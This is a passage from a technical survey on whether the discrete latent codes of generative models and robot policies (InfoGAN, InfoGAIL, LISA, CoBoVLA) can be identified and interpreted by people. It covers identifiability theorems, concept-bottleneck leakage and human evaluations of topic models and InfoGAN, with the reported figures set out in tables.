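If a code's values are drawn equally often, they may not match natural categories of different sizes. Suppose that drivers pass on the left in 80% of demonstrations, and that a code has two equally likely values. If the policy reproduces the drivers' proportions, the two values can't correspond to "left" and "right". At best, the policy always passes on the left when given one value, and passes on the left 60% of the time when given the other.

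Ojha, Singh and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with unbalanced image collections in *Elastic-InfoGAN*. They removed digits from MNIST in 50 random ways and did the same for rendered cars and chairs. They also used video frames of 40 people's faces, with 53 to 695 frames per person. On the unbalanced digits, some of InfoGAN's code values each produced several different digits, while others produced the same digit as each other.

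Elastic-InfoGAN changes two things. It adjusts the probabilities of the code values during training instead of fixing them in advance. It also trains the recognition network to respond similarly to an image and a slightly altered copy of it, and differently to different images. The alterations were small rotations and changes of size for digits, and included mirroring for cars, chairs and faces.

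Ojha and colleagues measured the result by generating 1,000 images for each code value and classifying them with a separate network trained on labels. The table gives the normalised mutual information between code values and categories, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no match.

| Probabilities of the values | Altered copies | Digits | Faces | Cars | Chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (InfoGAN) | no | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
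| True proportions | no | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Learned | no | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| True proportions | yes | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Learned (Elastic-InfoGAN) | yes | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Supplying the true proportions hardly helped with the digits and worsened the results for cars and chairs. Ojha and colleagues suggest that near-duplicate images may make the true proportions misleading. For cars and chairs, the altered copies accounted for most of the improvement. Without them, some code values each produced different cars in the same pose. Ojha and colleagues describe this as a valid way to group the images, though not the intended one.

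Choosing how to alter the copies takes human knowledge about which changes preserve an object's identity. A mirrored car is still a car, but a mirrored 2 is not a 2, and Ojha and colleagues did not use mirror images for the digits. They also gave the code as many values as there were categories. Elastic-InfoGAN therefore needs no labels for individual images, but its designers still build in a good deal of information about what they want it to find.

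### How much depends on chance

Along with their theorem, Locatello and colleagues published a large experiment on how reliably existing methods find the true factors. They tested six kinds of variational autoencoder (VAE), a system in which one network compresses an image into a few numbers and another reconstructs the image from them. Each kind adds its own term to the training objective to encourage disentanglement. They trained each kind on seven image collections, with six strengths for the added term and 50 random seeds, numbers that fix the chance events in a training run, such as the network's initial weights. This produced more than 12,000 trained models. The true factors were known for every image, so they could score each model on six measures of disentanglement.

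The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. A run with poor settings and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with good settings and an unlucky seed.

This would matter less if people could recognise the good runs. Locatello and colleagues looked for ways to do so without labels, and found that quantities available during training, such as the error in the reconstructed images, were of little use. They also tried reusing the settings that had scored best on one collection. With a new seed on the same collection and the same measure, these settings did at least as well as a randomly picked model in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different collection, and to 54.9% when the measure also changed, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Even when the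 settings are good, people still cannot use them to decide which seed to keep.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extends the study to more than 14,000 models, adds photographs of a robotic arm, and reaches the same conclusion. All these models had ten continuous latent variables, so the percentages do not apply to discrete codes. There is much less evidence for InfoGAN's discrete code, but it includes Kim and Mnih's five reruns on digits, which gave inconsistent results. The scores that Mukherjee and colleagues published for discrete codes, and those published by Kuefler and Kochenderfer, also depend on using labels to pick the best run, which is impossible with unlabelled data.

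### Assumptions that make a code identifiable

Kivva and colleagues proved that the data can determine a discrete code if the generator has a suitable structure. In their model, a discrete variable U selects one of several bell-shaped clusters, the program draws a list of continuous numbers Z from that cluster, and a function f turns Z into the output, possibly with some added noise:

U → Z → X

The function f must be piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and may only stretch, rotate, shear and shift the inputs within each region. Many ordinary neural networks compute such functions. f also must not map too many inputs to the same output, as the absolute value does when it maps both −1 and 1 to 1.

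With a single discrete variable, these conditions are enough for the data to determine how many clusters there are, how common each one is and which outputs belong to it. Only the numbering of the clusters and the coordinates of Z remain undetermined. Both main assumptions are needed, because if f can be any function, or Z can have any distribution, different models can again produce the same data.

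With several discrete variables, the components of Z must also be independent within each cluster, and at least two clusters must differ in how stretched they are along each axis. This rules out the rotation in Locatello and colleagues' proof, because such clusters, unlike a round cloud, change when rotated. In addition, the set of components that one discrete variable affects must not be contained in the set that another affects.

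This last condition rules out the mixed code for squares and circles. Suppose one component of Z controls the outline and another the colour. The original codes a and b each affect one component. In the mixed version, u affects both components and v affects only the colour, so the components v affects are a subset of those u affects. But real factors can overlap in the same way, and the theorem would not apply if, for example, one property of a face changed the whole picture and another changed only the mouth.

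The theorem also assumes that the distributions match exactly. Kivva and colleagues note that models of this type can approximate any distribution, so a generator that grouped digit images by stroke thickness could presumably produce nearly the same distribution as one that grouped them by digit. They leave open how many examples it would take to tell such models apart. They trained a related system on MNIST ten times, and the latent variables from different runs had correlations of about 0.7 or 0.9, depending on how strict the comparison was. Their proof is about models that maximize likelihood, which InfoGAN's adversarial training does not calculate.

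*Deep Discrete Encoders* (Lee and Gu, 2025) gives a similar guarantee for layers of two-valued latent variables. It requires each latent variable to have at least three "pure children", which are variables in the layer below that depend on it and on no other latent variable. The children of the lowest latent layer are parts of the data, such as counts of particular words. The mixed code fails this condition too, because everything that depends on v also depends on u. To settle which value is called 1, Lee and Gu require each latent variable to have a positive overall effect on the layer below. They applied the method to newsgroup posts, images and students' response times. Each step in their generator is a weighted sum followed by a known function, with many of the weights set to zero, so people can read off which words a topic makes more common. The guarantee therefore applies to a generator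 that is much less opaque than InfoGAN's.

Recent work on videos is closer to InfoGAIL. It tries to learn a code for what happens between one frame and the next when no one has recorded the actions. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, proved that a training objective with an added entropy term can identify these actions under suitable conditions, and suggests that this explains why discrete action codes work well in practice. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) uses differences between demonstrators. An action has the same effect whoever performs it, but some demonstrators choose it more often than others, so comparing their recordings helps to separate the actions. This requires a record of who produced each demonstration, which InfoGAIL does not have.

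### Preferences in place of proofs

Other researchers add a preference to the training objective and test whether it helps. Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2020) point out in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* that a completely mixed set of codes can have as much mutual information with the images as a disentangled one. Their system, InfoGAN-CR, generates two images that share the value of one code and differ in the others. An additional network predicts which code the images share, and the generator is rewarded when the prediction is correct. This is meant to make each code produce a distinctive kind of change.

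On dSprites, a collection of simple shapes that vary in size, rotation and position, this raised the average score of continuous codes on Kim and Mnih's measure of disentanglement from 0.82 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. In the two-bit example, the same reward would not favour codes a and b over u and v. With a and b, half of the image pairs are identical and give no clue about which code they share, while the other half differ only in shape or only in colour, so the best possible network is right 75% of the time. With u and v, half of the pairs are again identical. The others differ only in colour if they share u, and in both properties if they share v, so the best possible accuracy is still 75%.

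The same is true whenever images fully reveal their codes. An ideal network's success then depends on how the program draws the codes, not on what the codes do to the image. The improvement on dSprites must therefore come from the limits of real networks, which learn to detect some changes more easily than others. Lin and colleagues also found cases where current methods fail, including objects that rotate freely in three dimensions and positions described by a distance and an angle.

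Their second proposal, ModelCentrality, selects a training run without using labels. It treats one trained model's codes as the true factors, scores the other models against them, and repeats this for every model. It then selects the model whose codes best match the rest. On dSprites the selected models scored 0.92, higher than models whose settings Lin and colleagues had tuned with labels. This partly answers Locatello and colleagues, who had found no reliable way to pick good runs. The method works if good runs resemble each other and bad ones go wrong in different ways. If most runs grouped cars by pose, ModelCentrality would probably select one of those.

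In *Where and What?*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) assume that a code people find easy to interpret usually changes a limited area of the image, as a code for a fringe changes the top of a face, and that the change looks simple. They built both assumptions into a generator with continuous codes. The second assumption also provides a way to compare trained models, which is to vary one code at a time in small steps, add up how different successive images look, and prefer the model with the lowest total.

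Unlike InfoGAN-CR's reward, this preference can distinguish the two versions of the two-bit example. Changing b or v alters only the colour. Changing a alters only the shape, while changing u alters both shape and colour, which should look like a bigger difference. The total is therefore lower for the unmixed codes.

Zhu and colleagues calculated the total for 1,800 of the models that Locatello and colleagues had trained on dSprites. Its rank correlations with four measures based on the true factors were between 0.15 and 0.49, rising to between 0.45 and 0.72 when models that used too few latent variables were excluded. To judge how different two images look, Zhu and colleagues used VGG16, an existing network trained on photographs that people had labelled, so what counts as simple depends partly on human labels. The assumption about limited areas does not suit dSprites, where a shape can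 appear anywhere. Adding it lowered the average score there from 83.5 to 81.5 out of 100, though scores varied by five to seven points between runs.

### True factors and familiar ones

In these experiments, the "true" factors of the synthetic images are the settings of the program that drew them, and people chose those settings because they had words for them. Other data may have several equally good descriptions. Zhu and colleagues give the example of colour, which a computer can store as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB) or as hue, saturation and brightness (HSV). Either set determines the colour completely. If a collection of images came from independent settings for red, green and blue, an ideal method would recover those three. But few people could predict what adding green to a pink wall would do, whereas most could predict the effect of making it darker.

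Proofs of identifiability can also concern properties other than whether people can interpret a code. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) examines whether an action code distinguishes the outcomes that matter for controlling a robot. Its condition is that the current state and the code together determine which of the recorded next states follows. A code value that moved an arm left in some states and right in others could satisfy this condition. A policy that takes the state into account could use such a value, but a person could not label it "left" or "right".

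## What discreteness adds, and how much of the output a code accounts for

People can try every value of a discrete code, such as all ten values of a digit code, whichever code a training run produces. A continuous code, such as InfoGAN's code for slant, has too many values to try them all. People can try −1, 0 and 1, but they have to assume that the values in between behave as expected.

A finite list of values also makes it possible to test every one. Bounding the rate of exceptions at 0.1% takes 3,000 random images per value, so a ten-valued code needs 30,000 images. At one second per image, a judge would need a little over eight hours. A program can also reject any untested setting, such as the [0.5, 0.5] that Li and colleagues gave their driving policy.

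### Codes in combination

The list grows quickly when a generator has several codes. The main text of the InfoGAN paper mentions four codes with twenty values each for images of chairs, which makes 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations. If each code had the same effect whatever the settings of the others, 80 labels would be enough. But codes can interact. In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues noticed that their continuous code for rotation worked differently for different types of chair. The more interaction people have to allow for, the more they have to test:

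| What people test | Cases | Images, at 3,000 per case | Time, at one image per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each value separately | 80 | 240,000 | 2.8 days |
| Each pair of values from two codes | 2,400 | 7.2 million | 83 days |
| Each full combination | 160,000 | 480 million | 15 years |

Some robot policies have far more combinations. *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) describes one that represents each short stretch of movement with two codes, each with 32 possible values, which gives 1,024 possible pairs. The policy plans three stretches at a time, so there are more than a billion possible plans. Nobody could label them all, so people can read the plans only if single values have recognisable effects.

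A discrete code can also divide a continuous property into steps. One of InfoGAN's ten-valued codes for celebrity photographs, for example, changed the direction the head faced. Suppose the angles are spread evenly over their range, and a code with k values cuts that range into k equal steps. Each step is 1/k as wide as the range, so the variance within a step is 1/k² of the total. Two steps leave 25% of the variance unexplained, and ten leave 1%. Ten steps are fine enough for most purposes, but people don't have a separate name for each one, and "slightly to the left" could describe two or three of them.

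### Coverage

That remaining 1% is variation that the code does not account for. The share that it does account for can be called the code's coverage. For a property y that people can measure on a scale, such as an angle, it is

coverage = 1 − E[Var(y | c)] / Var(y)

where Var(y) is the variance over all outputs and E[Var(y | c)] is the average variance among outputs that share a code value. For a property without a scale, such as which digit an image shows, one can use I(c; y) / H(y) instead, the fraction of the uncertainty about y that disappears when one learns the code.

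A code can maximize InfoGAN's information term and still have low coverage. Suppose a generator draws ten digits in 1,000 handwriting styles, all equally common, and the code selects the digit. The mutual information is 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten values. But the 10,000 possible images have an entropy of 9.21 nats, so the code covers only a quarter of the variation. With a million styles, it would cover a seventh. In both cases the code covers all of the variation in digit and none of the variation in style, so anyone reporting coverage has to name the property they measured.

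InfoGAIL's driving code is an extreme case because it provides at most one bit about a whole run. The action in each frame consists of three numbers, so recording only whether each number was high or low could take 300 bits over 100 frames. Someone who knew only that the code was set to "pass on the left" would therefore have little idea of the steering in frame 40, which depends mainly on the road and the other car. But the code accounts for nearly all of the variation in which side the car passes on.

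### Instructions that pass through a code

InfoGAN and InfoGAIL don't force any particular property of the output to depend on the code, so other inputs can also carry information about it. Designers can prevent this by passing the information the generator needs only through the code.

*LISA* (Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues, 2022) did this for written instructions to a simulated agent. A network called the skill predictor receives the instruction and the observations so far, and outputs a list of numbers. Vector quantisation then replaces this list with the closest entry in a codebook, a learned table that has 20 or 50 entries in most of the experiments. A second network, the policy, receives the chosen entry and recent observations, but not the instruction. The skill predictor chooses again every ten time steps. The two networks learn together by copying demonstrated actions.

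The policy's only inputs are the code and its observations, so an open drawer might be enough to make it close the drawer, whatever the instruction. Garg and colleagues checked this for one code value, number 14, by starting a simulated robot arm in front of an open drawer. The skill predictor selected 14 in all 20 runs for each of "close drawer", "push drawer" and "close container" (the dataset also calls the drawer a "container"). It never selected 14 for twelve other commands, such as "open drawer" and "close mug", in 20 runs each. The choice of this value therefore depended on the instruction and not just on the scene.

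To label the values, Garg and colleagues recorded which ones the system used for each instruction and made word clouds from the instructions. Because they didn't know which words had led to which value, they counted every word in an instruction toward every value used in that run. After "close drawer and turn faucet right", the word "faucet" would also count toward the value for closing the drawer. They then held some values fixed for a whole run and watched the arm. With value 14, it closed the drawer, as the word cloud suggested. They report "a high degree of success" but give no rate. They show another value in a picture labelled "turn faucet left", but in their results by task, LISA never succeeded at that instruction. The picture may come from a different training run.

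They also tried choosing the values by hand. For "close the drawer and turn the faucet right", they ran value 14 for 20 steps and then value 2 for 20 more. They show one success and one failure. In the failure, the arm closed the drawer but pulled it open again while reaching for the faucet. Choosing by hand worked less well than letting the skill predictor choose, because a skill depends on the observations as well as the instruction, and people "can only interpret the language part". The label covers which task the arm attempts but not how it moves, and how it moves can decide whether it succeeds.

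LISA lost little performance by using a discrete code. On a grid-world task, it reached 47% success with a discrete code and 51% with a continuous one. On the robot arm, it reached 66.7% with the discrete code and 60.0% with the continuous one. Garg and colleagues had hoped to find separate codes for colours and directions, which would have let them combine "white" with "right", but they did not observe any. They made and interpreted the word clouds themselves, and the paper reports no interpretation by anyone else.

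*ELA* (Hsu and Stone, 2026) describes a system that learns partly from videos with no record of the robot's commands. One network infers a code, called a "latent action", from two video frames, and a decoder turns this code alone into the robot's next few commands. The latent action therefore accounts for all of the decoder's output. But it also has to contain every detail of the movement, which makes a short label less likely to fit. Hsu and Stone also warn that the first network may memorise the picture instead of the movement, and they use quantisation to limit how much information it can pass on.

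### CoBoVLA: finding out which stage failed

CoBoVLA uses codes in two places. Arora and colleagues developed it as an alternative to ordinary vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements within one network. When such a model fails, people can't easily tell whether it misinterpreted the instruction or carried it out badly. CoBoVLA divides the work into three stages:

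1. A text encoder turns the instruction into step codes. Each step of the task gets six codes with 32 possible values each.
2. A planner receives the codes for the current step, two camera images and the robot's position. It outputs action codes for the next three stretches of movement.
3. An actor receives the action codes, the images and the position, and outputs motor commands. It receives neither the instruction nor the step codes.

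The action codes came from 1,693 demonstrations, which a program cut into segments. It looked for the cuts that described each demonstration in the fewest bits, counting the cost of a segment as

−log p(x | c) + log 32 + log 187 − log p(c₁ | previous c₁)

The first term is high if the pair of codes c reproduces the movement x poorly. The others are the number of nats needed to specify the second code of the pair, the segment's length (187 are possible) and the first code, c₁, which takes fewer nats if it often follows the previous one. The two fixed terms add up to 8.7 nats, so an extra cut has to improve the reproduction by at least roughly that much. For the step codes, a language model wrote 27,222 paraphrases of 231 instructions, and Arora and colleagues trained an encoder so that the codes for one paraphrase predicted those for another.

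They tested the system in simulation on ten tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. It succeeded in 91.4% of 500 runs with the standard instructions and in 81.1% of 4,092 runs with paraphrases it had not been trained on. For each paraphrase, they compared the step codes with those for the standard instruction:

| Step codes | Runs | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for the standard instruction | 3,459 | 91.0% |
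| Different | 633 | 27.2% |
| – those of another task | 181 | 0% |
| – those of none of the ten tasks | 417 | 32.9% |
| – the right ones plus an unnecessary second step | 35 | 100% |

When given another task's codes, the planner followed that task's plan in 175 of 181 runs. When paraphrases replaced "cabinet" with "sideboard" in "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", the encoder almost always produced the codes for putting the bowl on the plate. Anyone checking the codes could have caught this error before the robot moved.

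Of the 772 failed runs, Arora and colleagues attribute 461 to the text encoder, because the step codes were wrong; 90 to the planner, because its plan most resembled another task; and 221 to the actor. The division between planner and actor is approximate, since their method of matching plans to tasks was right for only 93.7% of successful runs with standard instructions.

They also estimate that success would rise from 81.1% to 91.3% if the encoder always produced the right codes. They calculated this by replacing the results of the 633 runs with those for the standard instruction from the same starting position, rather than by running the experiment. This is a reasonable shortcut because only the first stage receives the words, so with the right codes the planner would have had the same input as in the standard run. The estimate also implies that about 45 of the 633 runs would have failed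 even with the right codes, so a few of the 461 failures may have had other causes as well.

People can make this diagnosis without understanding the codes, because they only have to notice that the encoder produced 13 13 13 27 13 13 instead of 16 16 16 27 16 16 to see that it has confused two tasks. This ease of comparison is a real benefit of discrete codes, but it isn't evidence that people can interpret them. With only ten tasks, a simpler system might do as well. Arora and colleagues point out that one could match each paraphrase to the closest standard instruction and pass that to an existing policy, but they did not try this.

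In this system, discreteness also helped performance. When Arora and colleagues gave the planner the continuous numbers from before quantisation, success on a sample of 200 paraphrases fell from 77% to 65.5%, though they trained each version only once.

### CoBoVLA's dictionary

Arora and colleagues call the action codes "readable" and publish a dictionary of them. A program generated the dictionary from the demonstrations. It lists each code's average movement and whether the gripper was open or closed. Some entries are clear. Code 27 closes the gripper in 91% of its segments, codes 30 and 10 always open it, and code 0 lifts the arm with the gripper closed.

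Other entries are much less informative. The dictionary describes the movement as "small" for eight of the 32 codes. Two of these open the gripper, but the other six have no named direction or gripper change, and those six make up about a quarter of all segments. Codes 4, 6, 7 and 19 have the same description, a downward movement with the gripper open. Codes 6 and 19 lower the arm by 5.5 and 5.0 units on average and last 11 and 12 control steps. The networks can distinguish these two, but a person watching the robot might not. The dictionary also covers only the first code of each pair, and it gives averages without showing how much the segments vary.

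The step codes have labels too. In the standard instructions, five of the six codes always share one value. Arora and colleagues interpret that value as the goal and the remaining code, the fourth, as the object. The two tasks that end on top of the cabinet share goal value 16, with object value 27 for the bowl and 17 for the wine bottle. But 27 also appears in the codes for "turn on the stove" and "open the middle drawer of the cabinet", which involve no bowl. Goal value 13 means the plate when the object value is 27 and the wine rack when it is 17. People can still look up each combination, but the labels for single values are unreliable.

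Even a correct combination of codes leaves much of the robot's behaviour undetermined. Arora and colleagues also gave it two-step instructions, including some to open a drawer and then move an object. In all 20 drawer runs, the step codes were right and the robot opened the drawer, but in 18 the arm closed it again as it swept past towards the object.

All the interpretations come from the designers or from their program's statistics. The paper does not report that anyone else watched the movements and named them, or predicted a movement from the dictionary.

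### Leakage

The value labelled "bowl" also occurs in tasks without a bowl, so it must represent something other than its label. Researchers have studied a similar problem in concept bottleneck models. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains, these models first predict a set of concepts that people have chosen and labelled, and then predict an answer from the concepts alone:

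x → c → y

Leakage occurs when the concept layer contains information from outside the set of concepts, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). For example, a model might use movement data to judge whether a patient's tremors have increased, and base a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease on that judgement. With leakage, the diagnosis might depend on something other than tremors, even though "tremors" is the only label a doctor can see.

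Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed this with handwritten digits. Their model had to decide whether a digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the images, so both concepts were always false and the model should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The concepts were "soft", meaning the model passed on probabilities instead of a yes or no. An image that looked slightly more like a four got a slightly higher probability of being one, and these small differences contained information about the other digits.

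In another experiment, the answer was yes if at least two of three numbers were positive, and the model had concepts for only two of them. Knowing the signs of two numbers settles the answer when they agree and leaves a guess when they differ, which gives an accuracy of 75%. The model exceeded 90% because it had learned to include information about the third number in the two soft concepts. Adding an unlabelled slot for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the slot didn't consistently represent that concept.

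### Whether hard codes cure leakage

A "hard" concept is either true or false, with nothing in between. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) states that models with hard concepts cannot leak "by definition", provided that they learn the concepts separately from the task. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as what soft concepts reveal about the answer beyond the hard ones,

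I(y; ĉ | c)

with ĉ for the soft concepts and c for the hard ones. If a model passes on only c, this is automatically zero. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) likewise describes leakage as a result of soft labels.

Others disagree. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) argues that hard concepts leak too, though less. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) attributes this leakage to incomplete sets of concepts, which lead a model to use unintended information to reach high accuracy.

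The best evidence for this side is another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues. They replaced the concepts with meaningless ones by dividing the space of possible images at random and recording which side of each division an image fell on. The model then had to tell odd digits from even ones, with an expected accuracy of 50% if the concepts contained no relevant information:

| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
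|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

So a hundred hard concepts that mean nothing to anyone still contained a lot of information about the digits, partly because of their capacity. Each yes-or-no concept can carry one bit, so eleven of them can form 2,048 patterns, enough for each of the 2,000 training images to have its own.

More recent tests seem to contradict this, but they used shuffled concept labels. Those labels have no relation to the images, so a model can learn nothing from them, whereas Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts were meaningless to people but did depend on the image. With shuffled labels in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with hard concepts stayed at or near chance on two sets of photographs, while a model with continuous concept activations remained almost as accurate as with the true labels.

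Hard codes therefore prevent a model from hiding information in small differences between probabilities, and they limit the total amount of information. They don't ensure that this information matches the label. For a latent code, one can calculate how much room is left. If people can recover the code from the image, then

I(c; x | label) = H(c | label)

which is the uncertainty about the code that remains once one knows the label. With ten values and one digit for each, nothing remains, so the code can't carry anything else. If the designers had chosen twenty values and each digit had two, 0.69 nats would remain, and the code could use them for slant or for something that nobody has noticed.

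A generator can also have the opposite problem, in which information that belongs to a labelled code passes through another channel. Concept bottleneck generative models combine labelled concepts with an "unknown" channel for everything the concepts leave out, much as InfoGAN combines codes with noise. To keep the two separate, a training penalty pushes their internal representations towards being orthogonal (at right angles). *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) uses the same penalty and acknowledges that it "encourages, but does not guarantee" a separation. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a related technique, which makes concepts uncorrelated, fails because uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has no correlation with its square, yet completely determines it.

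People can detect such a bypass by holding the labelled code fixed, resampling everything else and checking whether the labelled property changes. In Kim and Mnih's reruns of InfoGAN, the digit often changed while the code stayed fixed.

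## What tests with people have found

InfoGAN, InfoGAIL, LISA and CoBoVLA report labels that came from the researchers themselves or from a program. To learn whether anyone else would think of the same labels, researchers have to ask people who did not help build the system. Some of the first to do this studied topic models, which sort the contents of a large collection of documents by theme.

In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the most influential topic model, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and a document is a mixture of topics. The model produces each word of a document by picking a topic from the mixture and drawing a word from that topic's list. The topic is therefore a discrete latent variable. Topics are learned without labels, and the user chooses how many there are, just as InfoGAN's designers choose how many values a code can take. But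 anyone can read a topic's list of probabilities, so if people still can't say what the topic means, the opacity of a neural network can't be the reason.

### Finding the intruder

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced two tests of whether topics make sense to people. In one, word intrusion, participants see a topic's most probable words along with an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another, and try to pick it out. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with six words: painting, paintings, casualties, painter, literary, poems. "Casualties" stands out because the other five relate to the arts. If those five had nothing in common, participants could only guess, and about one in six would be right.

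In topic intrusion, a participant sees a document and several topics, and picks the topic that doesn't fit the document. This tests whether the model assigns topics to the same documents a reader would, whereas word intrusion tests whether a topic has a recognisable theme.

Chang and colleagues ran these tests on topic models of newspaper and Wikipedia articles. Researchers had mostly judged topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to documents it wasn't trained on. Chang and colleagues found that models with higher held-out likelihood could have topics that meant less to people.

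### Scores that stand in for people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a score that a program could calculate. The usual choice is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how often the top words of a topic occur near each other in a large reference collection. For two words a and b it is

NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] / (−log P(a, b))

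where P(a) is the share of short stretches of text that contain a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both words. If each word occurs in 1% of stretches and they occur together in 0.5%, the score is log 50 / log 200, or 0.74. If the words occur independently, it is zero. A topic's score combines all pairs of its top words.

Studies of older topic models had found that the automated coherence score tends to agree with human judgements, and researchers then relied on it for neural topic models. Hoyle and colleagues examined forty papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed more coherent topics than earlier work, and found that none had systematically tested the claim with people. They also compared LDA with two neural models, asking crowdworkers to rate topics and pick out words that did not belong. In some cases, one model was best by the automated score but the crowdworkers' results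 showed no winner.

Their examples suggest that one reason is unfamiliar vocabulary. A neural model's topic with the words "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae" scored 0.456, higher than LDA's "tropical, storm, hurricane, cyclone, depression" at 0.394. The words about fungi do belong together, but few people know all of them. Hoyle and colleagues also suggest that a score may stop being a good measure once researchers optimise for it. The same concern applies to InfoGAN's bound on mutual information, because training raises it directly.

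A more recent comparison, *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026), found an even clearer disagreement between automated coherence scores and human performance. The study applied six topic-modelling methods to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals and recruited ten philosophy students as annotators. Five of them tried to pick out the intruder among five words, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. Top2Vec had the highest automated coherence but the lowest accuracy, at 69%. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence and the highest accuracy, at 90%. Some intruders were harder to find because they were close in meaning to the topic's words, but adjusting for this did not change either method's rank. The confidence intervals for individual models were wide, so the extremes are more reliable than the order in between.

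The other five students saw eight words and had to say whether they came from one topic or two similar ones. Top2Vec did best on this test, so its topics were relatively easy to tell apart, although people often couldn't find the theme that the words in each topic had in common. A latent code with high mutual information can have the same weakness.

### Matching an image by hand

Ross and colleagues put InfoGAN itself before outside participants. Their main task, interactive reconstruction, works as follows:

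1. The program draws two settings of the codes and displays the image that each produces. One is the starting image and the other is the target.
2. The participant changes the starting image with a slider for each continuous code and a row of unlabelled buttons for each discrete one. The image updates with every move.
3. The program displays how closely the two images agree. The participant solves the question by reaching a set threshold, and may skip it after trying for long enough.

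Ross and colleagues expected people to be faster and more successful if they understood the codes. To check this, they first used models whose interpretability they thought they knew in advance. One dataset was dSprites. The other consisted of curves that add a straight line to a wave,

x(t) = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

so that the five codes set the slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, they compared a model that used these familiar properties as its codes with an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs data as a VAE does but has nothing to keep its codes separate or meaningful. Fifteen crowdworkers per dataset tried both models and a VAE.

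With the familiar codes, participants solved 75% of the questions on shapes and 83% of those on curves. They solved 51% and 63% with the VAE, and 15% and 34% with the autoencoder. The task could therefore detect a large difference in interpretability.

### InfoGAN's results

For handwritten digits, Ross and colleagues recruited new crowdworkers, who each answered seven questions about a single model, and kept 15 participants per model. Each digit appeared in pure black and white, and agreement was the number of pixels that were white in both images divided by the number that were white in at least one. Participants had to reach 75% agreement but could skip a question after 45 seconds of active effort.

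The comparison included two models that were not in the earlier tests. One was a β-TCVAE, a VAE with a penalty that pushes its latent variables towards statistical independence. The other was a β-TCVAE with an added discrete code, for which the correct digit was supplied during training. Figures after ± in the table are standard deviations. Difficulty is the participants' rating from 1 to 7, and the error score is the difference between the two images, added up over the time participants spent trying to match them.

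| Model | Share of questions solved | Difficulty | Error score (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.38 ± 0.23 | 5.60 ± 1.62 | 15.7 ± 4.3 |
| VAE | 0.40 ± 0.31 | 5.87 ± 1.15 | 18.6 ± 13.7 |
| InfoGAN | 0.51 ± 0.31 | 5.67 ± 1.30 | 21.3 ± 8.6 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 ± 0.26 | 5.00 ± 1.41 | 16.0 ± 13.1 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 0.73 ± 0.24 | 3.40 ± 1.54 | 6.3 ± 4.7 |

Participants who used InfoGAN solved an average of 3.6 of the seven questions, compared with 2.7 for the plain autoencoder and 5.1 for the model with digit labels. But they found the task about as hard as the autoencoder group did, and their error score was the worst of the five groups.

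For the digits, Ross and colleagues give exact p-values for the autoencoder against the model with digit labels, but they published the comparisons with InfoGAN only as stars in a figure. Applying their t-test to the averages and standard deviations in the table gives these approximate p-values for InfoGAN:

| InfoGAN compared with | Questions solved | Difficulty | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
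| Autoencoder | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.04 (InfoGAN worse) |
| VAE | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 0.05 | 0.0002 | under 0.0001 |

Ross and colleagues ran 435 tests, so they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.00011. By that standard, the only clear finding about InfoGAN is that it had a worse error score than the model with digit labels. The study doesn't establish that people understood InfoGAN's codes better than those of a plain autoencoder, which isn't designed to be interpretable.

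The study also does not establish that the two models are equally hard to understand. The difference in questions solved is 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.34, so InfoGAN could be slightly worse or much better. The study would have needed about 70 participants per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.13.

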